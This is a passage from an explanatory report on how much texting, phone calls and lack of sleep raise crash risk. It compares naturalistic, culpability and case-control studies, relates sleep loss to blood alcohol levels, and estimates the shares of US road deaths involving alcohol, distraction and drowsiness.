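The best single estimate is therefore that texting doubles the risk of crashes of all kinds, but this is probably too low for the crashes that texting drivers cause. The increase is smaller over a whole trip. If the risk is otherwise constant, texting for three minutes of a 30-minute trip raises the trip's risk by about 12% at an odds ratio of 2.2, and by about 51% at 6.1.

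### What the driver would otherwise be doing

Model driving is an unusually strict standard because it excludes all the time drivers spend doing something distracting. That is more than half of their driving time, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). In the slides *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, Dingus acknowledges that comparing against model driving produces higher odds ratios.

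A reanalysis, *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, shows how much difference it makes. Dingus and colleagues had reported an odds ratio of 2.2 for talking on a hand-held phone. The reanalysis reproduced that figure from the SHRP 2 database and also counted the clips that the original comparison left out:

| | Talking on a phone | No secondary task | All driving without a phone conversation |
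|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 34 | 235 | 776 |
| Clips of normal driving | 626 | 9,420 | 18,991 |

The odds ratio for talking on a phone is (34 ÷ 626) ÷ (235 ÷ 9,420), or 2.2, when drivers who were talking are compared with drivers who had no secondary task. It falls to (34 ÷ 626) ÷ (776 ÷ 18,991), or 1.3, when the same drivers are compared with everyone who wasn't talking on a phone. If the texting estimate of 6.1 fell in the same proportion, it would be a little under 4.

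The original ratio of 2.2 also includes some of the risk from other activities. Of the 34 drivers who crashed while talking, 18 were also doing something else, such as dialing or browsing, compared with 92 of the 626 who were talking during normal driving. All of these talking drivers were compared with drivers who had no secondary task. Counting only drivers who were talking and doing nothing else gives a ratio of about 1.2.

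Model driving was not always good driving either. Of the 235 drivers who crashed while doing no secondary task, 141 had made an error such as going too fast for the conditions.

Model driving is a valid reference for measuring how far a texting driver falls short of an attentive one. Ordinary driving gives a better idea of what would change if the driver put the phone away, since the driver might then eat or adjust the radio instead. As Anne McCartt of IIHS said in the institute's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015), "putting down the phone does not mean a driver is paying attention". Earlier IIHS research found that bans on phone use and texting reduced phone use but not crashes. The researchers suggested that drivers may have switched to hands-free calls or found other distractions.

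Crash severity affects the estimates. When IIHS researchers left tyre strikes out of their own analysis of SHRP 2, the odds ratios rose for every distraction they examined. The odds of a crash while handling a phone were then about five times the odds while driving and doing nothing else, and the increase for talking became statistically significant. IIHS did not adjust these ratios for the driver or the conditions, which probably helps explain why they are higher than those of Owens and colleagues. SHRP 2 recorded no fatal crashes, so none of its estimates measures how much texting raises the risk of death.

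### Is talking on the phone dangerous?

Researchers agree that looking at a phone while driving is dangerous but disagree about talking on one. In simulators, people who talk on a phone react more slowly and have more collisions. Higgins and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 studies, which found that phone calls delayed reactions by an average of 0.25 seconds, with both hand-held and hands-free phones. Owens and colleagues describe an experiment on real roads in which drivers who worked through math problems on a hands-free call stared more at the road straight ahead, scanned their surroundings less and braked hard more often.

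Two studies of real crashes seemed to confirm the danger. Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997) used phone records to compare the ten minutes before a crash with the same period on the previous day, and estimated that talking on the phone made a crash about four times as likely. They found no evidence that hands-free phones were safer. McEvoy's study of hospital patients in Perth also found a roughly fourfold increase. Both estimates are open to Young's objection that some people weren't driving during the comparison period.

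Studies that film drivers mostly find little or no extra risk:

- Olson and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 1.04 for truck drivers talking on a hand-held phone, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.22. For hands-free calls it was 0.44, which implies that talking made an event less likely.
- Klauer and colleagues found no increase for teenagers or adults, according to the US National Institutes of Health, which helped to fund the study.
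- The National Academies analysis of rear-end conflicts gave a ratio of 0.1, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.7. None of the drivers who crashed had been talking on a phone.
- Owens and colleagues estimated 1.16 for hand-held conversation, with an interval of 0.50 to 2.70. Hands-free calls were too rare for them to estimate the risk.

David Strayer, a University of Utah scientist who studies phone use in simulators, said the result from Klauer and colleagues was completely at odds with his own. In the Los Angeles Times' *Texting, dialing while driving raise crash risk, study confirms*, he argued that cameras can show where drivers look but not whether they are paying attention. A driver on the phone may not swerve, he said, but "you just might run through a red light". Sensors that detect hard braking and swerving would miss that unless a crash followed. The newspaper also noted that Klauer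 and colleagues had not separated hand-held from hands-free calls.

Strayer's objection is strongest against studies that rely on near-crashes. Owens and colleagues found no clear increase in risk even when they counted only crashes, which would include cases where a driver runs a red light and hits someone. Their confidence interval rules out a fourfold increase for hand-held calls, but not a doubling.

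Dingus replies to Strayer more directly, arguing that if absent-minded driving caused many crashes, the SHRP 2 video should show many drivers looking straight ahead and failing to react, but it shows very few. Only 2 of the 905 crashes involved a hands-free call, but these calls were also rare in normal driving, so we can't conclude from that number alone that they are safe.

Olson and colleagues question whether simulator results apply to real roads, because drivers on the road can wait for a quiet stretch before making a call, while in a simulator the experimenter decides when the phone rings. Higgins and colleagues offer the same explanation for their finding that talking had no significant effect on reaction times in SHRP 2. Talking may also help tired drivers stay alert, which is one possible reason for the low ratios among truck drivers. But many of those truckers drove at night on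 divided highways with little traffic, so the calls may not have made them safer.

Both sets of findings could be accurate. A conversation can slow a driver's reactions without causing many more crashes if drivers mostly talk when little is happening around them. A call would still be risky in heavy traffic, where a quarter of a second matters more. Making a call can also involve reaching for the phone and dialing, and both sharply raised the risk among teenagers in Klauer and colleagues' study.

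### How common is phone use at the wheel?

Phone use has changed faster than the evidence on its risks. In the truck study, filmed from 2004 to 2007, drivers were texting in only 0.03% of clips of routine driving. In SHRP 2, which ran from 2010 to 2013, car drivers were talking on a phone in 3.2% of clips of normal driving. Smartphones rose from 2% of the US mobile phone market in 2005 to 81% in 2016, according to Owens and colleagues. They also cite a simulator study in which drivers wandered more within their lane when texting on a touch screen than on a keyboard. Texting may therefore be more dangerous now than it was during the truck study and SHRP 2.

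Young and inexperienced drivers seem both more likely to use phones at the wheel and less able to manage the distraction. *Risk factors of mobile phone use while driving in Queensland*, a survey of Australian drivers, found that those who had held a license for less time were more likely to report texting, browsing or talking while driving. It also cites naturalistic research in which phone use of any kind had an odds ratio of 3.53 for drivers aged 16 to 20 and 2.11 for those aged 30 to 64.

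Few researchers have measured phone use at the wheel in low- and middle-income countries, where the risk of severe crashes is highest, according to Maposse, Laflamme and colleagues (2025). For *Prevalence of cell phone use while driving in different urban settings*, they observed drivers at intersections, on straight roads and beside markets in Maputo, Mozambique.

Recent work still relies on older risk estimates. *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles*, a simulator study from December 2025, cites a two- to ninefold increase in crash risk for phone tasks and repeats the SHRP 2 figure of 6.1 for texting. The crash data behind that figure come from people who were steering the car themselves, so the figure may not apply to a driver who picks up a phone while partial automation is on.

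## How much does lack of sleep raise the risk of a crash?

A driver who has slept four to five hours in the past day is probably two to four times as likely to crash as one who has slept seven or more. The risk is higher still for drivers who have slept less than four hours, but how much higher is very uncertain because the data include so few of them. The evidence is weaker than for alcohol, mainly because researchers usually have to ask drivers how much they slept.

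Lack of sleep is also only one cause of drowsiness. Drivers can be drowsy because they are driving at an hour when the body is naturally sleepy, have been at the wheel too long, or have a disorder that breaks up their sleep every night. A trucker driving at 4 a.m. can have all of these problems at once.

### What tiredness does to a driver

Sleep loss quickly makes it harder to keep watching for rare events, such as a car ahead braking on a quiet highway. *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss on Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral Processes*, a 2025 review, describes slower responses, more lapses of attention and less consistent performance. In a lapse, a person briefly fails to respond to something in plain view, sometimes with their eyes open. A microsleep is a few seconds of actual sleep, during which the driver neither brakes nor steers away. *Reducing crash risk for young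 drivers* gives this as the reason sleep-related crashes tend to be more severe.

Most drivers who crash after a short night have not fallen asleep at the wheel. Brian Tefft, a researcher at the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, described his findings in Safety+Health's *The more sleep drivers miss, the higher their risk of being in a crash*. Drivers who had missed an hour or two of sleep made the same mistakes as rested drivers, such as misjudging another vehicle's speed, but more often. Even among drivers who crashed after less than four hours of sleep, just under a third had fallen asleep at the wheel.

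Tired people often underestimate how impaired they are. *Sleep deficiency and motor vehicle crash risk in the general population* (Gottlieb, Ellenbogen and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which people who slept too little for many days soon stopped feeling more impaired, while their test scores kept falling. Coffee can add to this misjudgment. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* (Lowrie and Brownlow, 2020), 30 young adults stayed awake for 24 hours and drove in a simulator before and after a cup of coffee. Their average rating of their own fitness to drive rose from 2.5 to 3.4 on a five-point scale after the coffee, but they kept to their lane less well and reacted no faster. The coffee was weak, with 60 to 85 mg of caffeine, and the participants may have been more tired by the second test. They still had some sense of their impairment, since those who felt more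 impaired tended to drive worse.

### Tefft's two analyses of US crashes

The most detailed figures on hours of sleep come from a federal investigation of US crashes between July 2005 and December 2007. Investigators went to the scene and asked drivers when they had slept in the previous 24 hours. *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Risk of Motor Vehicle Crash Involvement* (Tefft, 2016) used the records of 7,234 drivers in 4,571 crashes, all serious enough to bring an ambulance crew and a tow truck.

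Nobody had recruited control drivers at the roadside, so Tefft used the culpability method. He compared 3,579 drivers whose own error or unsafe act had led to the crash with 3,655 drivers who had not contributed in this way. The number of non-contributing drivers is a proxy for the amount of driving, so the ratio of contributing to non-contributing drivers can be used in place of crashes per mile.

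Among drivers who had slept less than four hours, 74 had contributed to the crash and 6 had not, a ratio of 12.3 to 1. Among those who had slept seven hours or more, 3,026 had contributed and 3,282 had not, a ratio of 0.92 to 1. The first ratio is 13.4 times the second. Tefft then weighted the sample to represent crashes nationwide and adjusted for age, time of day, recent changes in sleep schedule and whether the crash happened at an intersection, which lowered this figure to 11.5.

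An odds ratio usually approximates relative risk only when the outcome is rare, and about half of the drivers had contributed to their crash. The odds ratio still estimates relative risk here because the comparison group measures the amount of driving, so the ratio compares crash rates directly.

Tefft published a second analysis of the same investigations in the journal *Sleep* in 2018. Its results appear in *How Tired is Too Tired to Drive?*, a review of 61 studies by Sprajcer, Dawson and colleagues (2023). The table gives the odds ratios from both analyses for causing a crash, relative to well-rested drivers, with 95% confidence intervals.

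| Sleep in the past 24 hours | 2016 report | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 hours | 1.3 (1.1–1.7) | 1.3 (1.04–1.7) |
| 5–6 hours | 1.9 (1.3–2.6) | 1.9 (1.1–3.2) |
| 4–5 hours | 4.3 (2.2–8.3) | 2.9 (1.4–6.2) |
| Under 4 hours | 11.5 (2.9–45.7) | 15.1 (4.2–54.5) |

The figure for drivers who slept less than four hours depends on the six who did not contribute to their crashes. When Tefft tried a broader definition of contributing to a crash, three of those six moved to the contributing group and the ratio rose from 11.5 to 16.6.

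In the 2016 report, drivers who had slept at least four hours less than usual had 10.2 times the crash rate of drivers who had slept their usual amount. Those who usually slept four to five hours had 5.4 times the rate of those who usually slept seven or more, with an interval of 1.6 to 17.6.

All of this assumes that the non-contributing drivers represent everyone on the road. Sanjay Patel, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, told Tamara Mathias of Reuters Health that some of them may have been partly responsible for their crashes, for example by being slow to swerve. In that case, the comparison group would include too many tired drivers, and the ratios would be too low.

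In a national time-use survey, however, 9% of drivers had slept for less than six hours, compared with only 1.5% of the non-contributing drivers. Average sleep was almost identical, at 8 hours 17 minutes for drivers in the survey and 8 hours 19 minutes for the non-contributing drivers. If the survey better represents the drivers who were on the road, the ratios are much too high. Tefft suggests that people may drive less after a short night, or may do much of that driving between midnight and 6 a.m., when the investigators recorded no crashes.

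The estimates could also be too low, because the missing night hours may include the most dangerous driving. Drinking could make them too high, because fewer than 4% of the drivers took an alcohol test and Tefft could not adjust for drinking.

### The Auckland study and the pooled evidence

For *Driver sleepiness and risk of serious injury to car occupants*, Connor, Norton and colleagues (2002) interviewed 571 drivers from the Auckland region of New Zealand whose crashes had killed someone or put someone in hospital. If a driver could not answer, they interviewed a relative or other proxy. They compared these drivers with 588 others sampled from traffic at 69 randomly chosen points on the road network. They also adjusted for alcohol.

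In the Auckland study, drivers who had slept five hours or less had 2.7 times the odds of such a crash (confidence interval 1.4 to 5.4). Those who had slept five to seven hours showed no greater risk than those who had slept more. The study was about a sixth of the size of Tefft's and could easily have missed a 30% increase, so the two results may not conflict. For three hours or less the odds ratio was 47, but that estimate is based on only two control drivers.

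Drivers who remembered feeling sleepy had 8.2 times the odds of crashing of those who remembered feeling alert. Connor and colleagues think this ratio may be inflated, because people in hospital after a crash may look for an explanation and remember being sleepier than they were. Their memory of when they went to bed and got up is less open to reinterpretation.

Tefft's 4.3 and the Auckland study's 2.7 differ partly because the Auckland cases included drivers who had done nothing wrong, which pulls the odds ratio toward 1, as it does in studies of alcohol and texting. About half of the well-rested drivers in Tefft's data contributed to their crashes. If a night of four to five hours' sleep multiplies the crashes a driver contributes to by 4.3 and leaves other crashes unchanged, it multiplies all crashes by (4.3 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 2.7. The same calculation with the 2018 figure of 2.9 gives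 about 2.

The pooled estimates from Sprajcer and colleagues are lower:

- Under seven hours of sleep, compared with seven or more: 1.45 (1.01 to 2.50), from six studies.
- Under six hours, compared with six or more: 1.27 (1.08 to 1.45), from ten studies.
- Under five hours, compared with five or more: 1.63 (0.07 to 3.19), from two studies.

These estimates shouldn't be read as a curve, because each comes from different studies and the reference group for "under five hours" includes people who slept for five and a half. The pooling also mixes crashes with milder outcomes. The last estimate combines the Auckland study with one that counted lane crossings and found almost no effect. Sprajcer and colleagues call this combined result statistically significant, but its confidence interval includes 1, the odds ratio that means no effect. Their p-value of 0.04 matches a test of whether the odds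 ratio differs from 0 instead. Their broader conclusion, that risk roughly doubles below five hours of sleep, rests more on the individual studies than on this calculation.

### Time of day, time at the wheel and sleep disorders

The body clock makes people sleepy at certain hours even when they have slept enough. *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task on Young Drivers' Subjective and Objective Sleepiness* reports that the pressure to sleep is strongest between 4 and 6 a.m. and between 1 and 4 p.m. In Auckland, driving between 2 and 5 a.m. carried 5.6 times the crash risk of driving at other times, with an interval of 1.4 to 22.7, but the risk did not increase in the afternoon.

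Sleep loss and the body clock amplify each other's effects on driving. In the simulator experiment *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day on simulated driving performance*, participants crashed more the longer they went without sleep, and the gap between their best and worst times of day widened. How long they had been driving did not affect how often they crashed.

Time at the wheel may still matter for someone who starts out tired. Sprajcer and colleagues describe a study in which truck drivers who had slept less than seven hours began to drive worse earlier in the trip than those who had slept more. Monotony probably contributes, and *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* warns that automation may make drowsiness worse.

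The best-studied sleep disorder is obstructive sleep apnea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during the night, disturbing sleep. *Correlations of Obstructive Sleep Apnea Syndrome and Daytime Sleepiness with the Risk of Car Accidents* pooled 14 studies and found an odds ratio of 2.36 for crashes, with an interval of 1.92 to 2.91.

Sleep apnea seems to raise the risk of a crash mainly when it is severe. Gottlieb and colleagues recorded the sleep of 3,201 drivers aged 40 and over, and two years later asked them about crashes in the past year. Severe apnea raised the odds of a crash by 123%, moderate apnea by 13% and mild apnea by 7%. Drivers who usually slept six hours had 33% higher odds than those who slept seven or eight. The added risk was just as clear among people who did not report being unusually sleepy in the daytime.

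A study of about 58,000 patients seems to contradict this, but it counted only accidents that patients themselves blamed on sleepiness. The study, *Self-reported sleepiness and not the apnoea hypopnoea index is the best predictor of sleepiness-related accidents*, found that patients with apnea who did not feel sleepy at the wheel had no more of these accidents than patients without apnea, while those who did feel sleepy had ten times the risk. A driver who never notices being sleepy would not blame an accident on it. Gottlieb and colleagues counted crashes of every kind, so their result is the better evidence on whether drivers who feel alert are safe.

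### Hours awake expressed as a BAC

The claim that tired driving resembles drunk driving comes largely from laboratory studies. Researchers test the same people on the same task both after measured drinks and as they stay awake through the night, then work out how many hours awake lower their scores as much as a given BAC. *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) used a test of hand-eye coordination. People performed about as badly after 17 hours awake as at a BAC of 0.05, and about as badly after 24 hours as at 0.10.

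A second Australian team gave eight computer tests to 39 people, most of them from a road transport company. On average, performance matched a BAC of 0.05 after 17 to 19 hours awake, which is not long past an ordinary bedtime. It matched a BAC of 0.10 after 18 to 20 hours, much sooner than in Dawson and Reid's experiment.

These averages exaggerate the effect on a typical person, because the team left out anyone whose score never fell as far as the alcohol level. On some measures of accuracy, only about 40% of participants did as badly as they had at 0.05. The tests also ran into the early morning, so part of the decline may be due to the body clock. In their report for the Australian government, Williamson, Feyer and colleagues thought the effect on crash risk might well be similar to alcohol's, but said the link still needed research.

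Driving experiments give broadly similar BAC equivalents for lack of sleep. Tefft cites a simulator study in which drivers held their speed and lane position about as badly after 18.5 hours awake as at a BAC of 0.05, and about as badly after 21 hours as at 0.08. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* describes an experiment on real roads in which a night without sleep increased weaving about as much as a BAC of 0.08 does. Many of the drivers were too tired to finish the drive.

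### Is driving tired like driving drunk?

Weaving is where the two look most alike. Reaction times match less well, as the simulator results from Lowrie and Brownlow show. These are averages before coffee:

| | Rested | BAC just over 0.05 | 24 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the ideal path (higher is worse) | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Time to react by braking | 1.67 s | 1.76 s | 2.13 s |
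| Time to react by changing lane | 2.79 s | 2.93 s | 3.58 s |

No single BAC describes a tired driver, because sleep loss and alcohol impair different skills by different amounts. Sleep loss delayed braking by almost half a second, about five times as much as the alcohol did. In the experiment with eight tests, however, a BAC of 0.10 made people about 50% worse at tracking a moving target, compared with roughly 30% for a night awake. On a dull watch-keeping task, the night awake slowed responses by 57% and the alcohol by 42%.

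Drunk drivers also tend to speed up, while mildly tired drivers may slow down. Sprajcer and colleagues describe a simulator study in which people who had slept for about five hours drove more slowly than rested people, perhaps to compensate, but those who had slept for about four hours did not.

Tefft's comparison of short sleep with alcohol is rough. He compared his risk ratio of 4.3 for four to five hours of sleep with roadside estimates of 2.7 to 3.9 for a BAC of 0.08, and likened sleeping for less than four hours to a BAC of 0.12 to 0.15. But his ratios cover only drivers who contributed to a crash, while the roadside studies count every driver in one. When every driver is counted, four to five hours of sleep multiplies the risk by 2 to 2.7, which corresponds to a BAC between 0.05 and 0.08 on the Virginia Beach curve. Less than four hours multiplies it by about 6 (the data are consistent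 with anything from 2 to 23), which corresponds to a BAC a little above 0.10.

Even this comparison may overstate the risk from lack of sleep relative to alcohol. Someone was hurt in 77% of the crashes Tefft studied, whereas most of those in Virginia Beach damaged only property. Alcohol's odds ratio rises with crash severity, but Tefft found no sign that the ratio for lack of sleep does.

"Driving tired is like driving drunk" is a fair warning for someone who slept less than five hours, if "drunk" means near the legal limit. We can infer much less from the crash data about someone who slept well but has been awake for 17 hours, because the data record hours slept, while the laboratory comparisons with alcohol are based on hours awake. A driver who slept for four hours and left home at dawn, for example, is short of sleep but has not been awake for long.

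### Why drowsiness is harder to measure than alcohol

Sleepiness is harder to detect after a crash than drunkenness, because the crash wakes the driver and there is no equivalent of the breath test. Investigators therefore depend on what drivers tell them. In the US crash investigation, information about sleep was missing for 2,573 of 9,841 otherwise eligible drivers, mostly because nobody had interviewed them. In Auckland, a tenth of the interviews were with someone other than the driver, who had to estimate how sleepy the driver had felt. Such gaps help explain why earlier estimates of the share of crashes due to sleepiness ranged from about 3% to 30%.

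Hours of sleep are also a poor guide to how impaired an individual driver is. In Lowrie and Brownlow's experiment, some people had microsleeps after 24 hours awake and others were only mildly affected. People vary in their response to alcohol too, but BAC at least measures how much of it is in the body.

This makes a legal limit difficult to write and enforce. A 2003 New Jersey law lets prosecutors charge drivers who cause a crash after 24 hours or more without sleep. Sprajcer and colleagues think the evidence could support treating drivers as impaired after less than four to five hours of sleep, but police would still need a way to prove how long a driver had slept.

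Cameras can measure drowsiness without relying on drivers' memories. The usual measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time, over a minute or more, that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. Researchers can calculate it from in-car video of the minutes before a crash and compare it with its level during ordinary driving. Sunglasses and poor light can prevent the measurement, and a driver glancing down at a phone can look much like one whose eyes are closing. PERCLOS also misses lapses in which the eyes stay open.

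## How much of the road toll comes from these three causes?

In 2024, US crashes involving a driver with a BAC of 0.08 or more killed 11,904 people, or 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Crashes in which police recorded distraction accounted for 8% of deaths, and those in which they recorded drowsiness accounted for under 2%. The alcohol figure is fairly reliable, but the drowsiness figure is probably about ten times too low. The distraction figure is probably also too low, though nobody has measured by how much. All three figures count deaths in crashes where the condition was present, whether or not it caused the crash.

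### From relative risk to a share of crashes

A condition can make a driver far more likely to crash and still account for few crashes, because hardly anyone drives in that condition. The attributable fraction takes both into account. Call the risk of a crash per mile in the reference condition *r*. If drivers cover a share *p* of their miles in the risky condition, and its relative risk is RR, the average risk per mile is *r*(1 − *p*) + *r* × RR × *p*, which simplifies to *r*(1 + *p*(RR − 1)). If nobody drove in that condition, the average would fall to *r*. The attributable fraction is that fall as a share of the original risk:

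attributable fraction = *p*(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(RR − 1))

Drunk driving is rare but very risky. In Virginia Beach, 0.38% of the control drivers had a BAC of 0.08 or more, and the raw odds ratio for such drivers was 7.7. The share of police-reported crashes attributable to drunk driving is therefore (0.0038 × 6.7) ÷ (1 + 0.0038 × 6.7), or 2.5%.

Distraction is common but only mildly risky. TheScienceBreaker's *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions*, a summary of the SHRP 2 analysis by Dingus and colleagues, reports that distraction doubles the risk of a crash and is present for more than half of driving. With *p* at 0.5 and RR at 2, distraction accounts for 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%, of crashes. The doubling is probably too high, because it comes from an unadjusted comparison with model driving. But even if distraction raised the risk by only 20%, it would account for 9% of crashes,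 more than three times the share for drunk driving.

Drunk driving accounts for a much larger share of deaths than of crashes because its relative risk is much higher for deaths. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) reports that in 68% of alcohol-impaired-driving deaths in 2024, a driver had a BAC of 0.15 or more, far above the limit.

The share *p* has to describe driving and fit the data behind the relative risk. Tefft cites a national survey in which 2% of adults had slept for less than four hours in the past day. With Tefft's relative risk of 11.5, that share would mean such short sleep causes 17% of the crashes that drivers contribute to. This is impossible, because only 74 of the 3,579 contributing drivers (2%) had slept so little, and short sleep can't cause crashes in which it is absent. In the comparison group from the same investigation, 6 of 3,655 drivers had slept for less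 than four hours, which gives an attributable fraction of 1.7%.

### The official counts

| US traffic deaths in 2024 | Deaths | Share of all deaths | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a driver at a BAC of 0.08 or more | 11,904 | 30% | Alcohol test or statistical estimate |
| Crashes with a distracted driver | 3,208 | 8.2% | Police report |
| Crashes with a driver using a cellphone (included in the row above) | 437 | 1.1% | Police report |
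| Crashes with a drowsy driver | 644 | 1.6% | Police report |
| All crashes | 39,254 | 100% | Census of fatal crashes |

The total equals 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA may revise the 2024 figures slightly before it publishes the final file in early 2027.

Deaths have fallen since 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths that year, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, the second-lowest rate on record. That projection doesn't break down deaths by alcohol, distraction and drowsiness, so 2024 is the latest year with counts for all three. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 18,460 deaths in that period, 2% fewer than a year earlier.

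Britain has much safer roads than the United States, and alcohol explains only part of the difference. The Department for Transport estimates that about 300 people died in Britain in 2022 in crashes with a driver over the limit, which is 0.08 in England and Wales and 0.05 in Scotland. That was 18% of British road deaths, compared with just under a third in the United States that year. Britain had about 0.5 road deaths per 100 million miles, and the United States had 1.34. Without the deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes, the US rate would still have been about 0.9.

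### Why the alcohol count is better than the other two

The alcohol count starts from test results, which laboratories can obtain even for drivers who have died. Many drivers in fatal crashes have no recorded result, so NHTSA estimates their BAC with a statistical model. NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* explains that the agency built the model from all the available national data. The count is therefore partly estimated, but the estimates are supported by measurements from thousands of similar drivers.

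NHTSA's data on distraction come from police crash reports. Some states' forms have a box for distraction, while in others the information has to come from the officer's written account. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) warns that this difference could lead to underreporting in some states and overreporting in others. Officers also depend on drivers and witnesses to tell them what happened, and they can't ask a driver who died about phone use.

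Impaired drivers made up 61% of the people killed in alcohol-impaired crashes, while distracted drivers made up only 41% of those killed in crashes recorded as involving distraction. Distraction may be more dangerous to other people, but police may also be failing to identify many of the distracted drivers who die.

Video of drivers suggests that distraction plays a much larger role than police reports indicate. NHTSA cites an estimate by Blincoe and colleagues (2023), based on a naturalistic driving study, that distraction was involved in 29% of all crashes and 10,546 deaths in 2019. In police reports for 2024, the figure was 12% of crashes. The estimate for deaths is weaker. It equals 29% of the 36,355 deaths in 2019, so it appears to assume that distraction is as common in fatal crashes as in minor ones. SHRP 2 recorded no fatal crashes that could test this assumption.

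The attributable fraction provides a separate check on the phone figures. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* reports that roadside observers saw 4.5% of drivers handling a device, up from 3.0% a year earlier. Owens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.8 for texting, dialing and similar tasks. Together, these figures give an attributable fraction of about 3.5%, whereas police recorded phone use of any kind in 1.1% of crashes. The 3.5% may be somewhat high because the observers watch drivers at stop signs and traffic lights, where people are more likely to pick up a phone.

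### How many fatal crashes involve a drowsy driver?

Drowsiness is the most undercounted of the three. There is no roadside test for it, and many police forms don't distinguish between cases where the officer ruled it out and cases where the officer couldn't tell. NHTSA accepts that the true share of road deaths involving drowsiness could be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has used in-depth crash investigations to produce better estimates. The Foundation (2014) estimated that from 1999 to 2008, drowsy drivers were involved in 7% of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, 13% of those that sent someone to hospital and 17% of fatal ones. Its estimate for fatal crashes from 2009 to 2013 was 21%.

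The most recent figure comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024). Federal investigators had studied 20,292 drivers whose vehicles were towed, but couldn't tell whether the driver had been attentive in 41% of cases, or in 83% of cases where the driver died. The foundation built a model from the cases where they could tell, using details such as the time of day, the type of road and whether the car had drifted off the road. It then applied the model to every car, van and pickup driver in a fatal crash.

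The model estimated that 17.6% of fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver (95% confidence interval 11.9% to 23.4%). These crashes killed an estimated 29,834 people over five years, about 15% of all traffic deaths. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026) applied the same share to 2023 and estimated 6,326 deaths, ten times the official count.

To test the model, the foundation took the drivers whose state was known, hid whether 40% of them were drowsy, and had the model fill in the missing data. Over 100 trials, the estimated share of drowsy drivers was off by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. But this test can't show that the model works for fatal crashes, because investigators rarely knew whether those drivers were drowsy. Of the 655 drivers who died, they had classed only about 11 as drowsy. The estimate could also be too low, because investigators counted drivers as drowsy only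 if they had been dozing or asleep.

Video gives a more direct measure for less serious crashes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* classed drivers as drowsy if PERCLOS, the measure of eyelid closure, was 12% or more in the last one to three minutes before the crash. By that standard, drivers were drowsy in 8.8% to 9.5% of the 701 SHRP 2 crashes studied, and in 10.6% to 10.8% of those serious enough to report to the police. The share was 19% in darkness, about three times as high as in daylight.

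Macek cites an estimate that drivers were drowsy during 1.57% of normal driving in SHRP 2, so drowsiness was about six times as common before crashes as in normal driving. The video can't confirm the 17.6% figure for fatal crashes, but it makes the official 1.6% very hard to believe. The true share seems likely to be 10% to 20%.

### Involvement is not causation

Even a perfect count of crashes involving a condition would overstate how many it caused, because some would have happened anyway. NHTSA makes this point about its alcohol figures. If the relative risk (RR) is accurate, the share of crashes due to a condition is the share that involve it multiplied by (RR − 1) ÷ RR. The condition therefore accounts for 90% of the crashes that involve it at a relative risk of 10, and half at a relative risk of 2.

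The correction is small for alcohol. Zador and colleagues estimated that drivers aged 21 to 34 with a BAC of 0.09 had 6.3 times the sober risk of being in a fatal crash, and most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have a higher BAC than that. On these figures, alcohol caused at least 84% of the deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes, or about 25% of all traffic deaths. The true share would be lower if people who drive drunk are also riskier drivers when sober.

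The correction can be very large for distraction. In the truck study sponsored by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, drivers were doing something unrelated to driving in 60% of safety-critical events, but also in 56.5% of routine clips. The attributable fraction is (0.60 − 0.565) ÷ (1 − 0.565), or about 8%.

The shares also overlap, so adding 30% for alcohol, 29% for distraction and 15% for drowsiness to get about three-quarters of US traffic deaths would count many crashes more than once. The AAA Foundation estimates that among drivers in fatal crashes, 20% of those with a BAC of 0.08 or more were also drowsy, compared with 11% of those who hadn't been drinking. About a third of the drowsy drivers had some alcohol in their blood. Among car, van and pickup drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, 33% of those who were alcohol-impaired were also speeding, compared with 13% of the rest.

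Attributable fractions can't be added either. Suppose a driver who has been drinking and has hardly slept drifts off the road. If either sobriety or sleep alone would have prevented the crash, it counts in full toward both the alcohol and drowsiness fractions. With enough crashes like this, the fractions could add up to more than 100%.

### Does human error cause 94% of crashes?

Supporters of automated driving often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from a short NHTSA summary by Santokh Singh, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), which used the same federal investigation as Tefft. Investigators had chosen one "critical reason" for each crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle in about 2%, and to the road or weather in about 2%. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

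The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and is often only the last in a chain of failures. Suppose a driver takes a wet, unlit bend slightly too fast on worn tyres and hits a tree. The critical reason would probably be the driver's speed, although better tyres, street lighting or a crash barrier might have prevented the crash or made it less serious. Singh warns in the summary against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. In 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, urged the US Department of Transportation to stop using the 94% figure because it was misleading.

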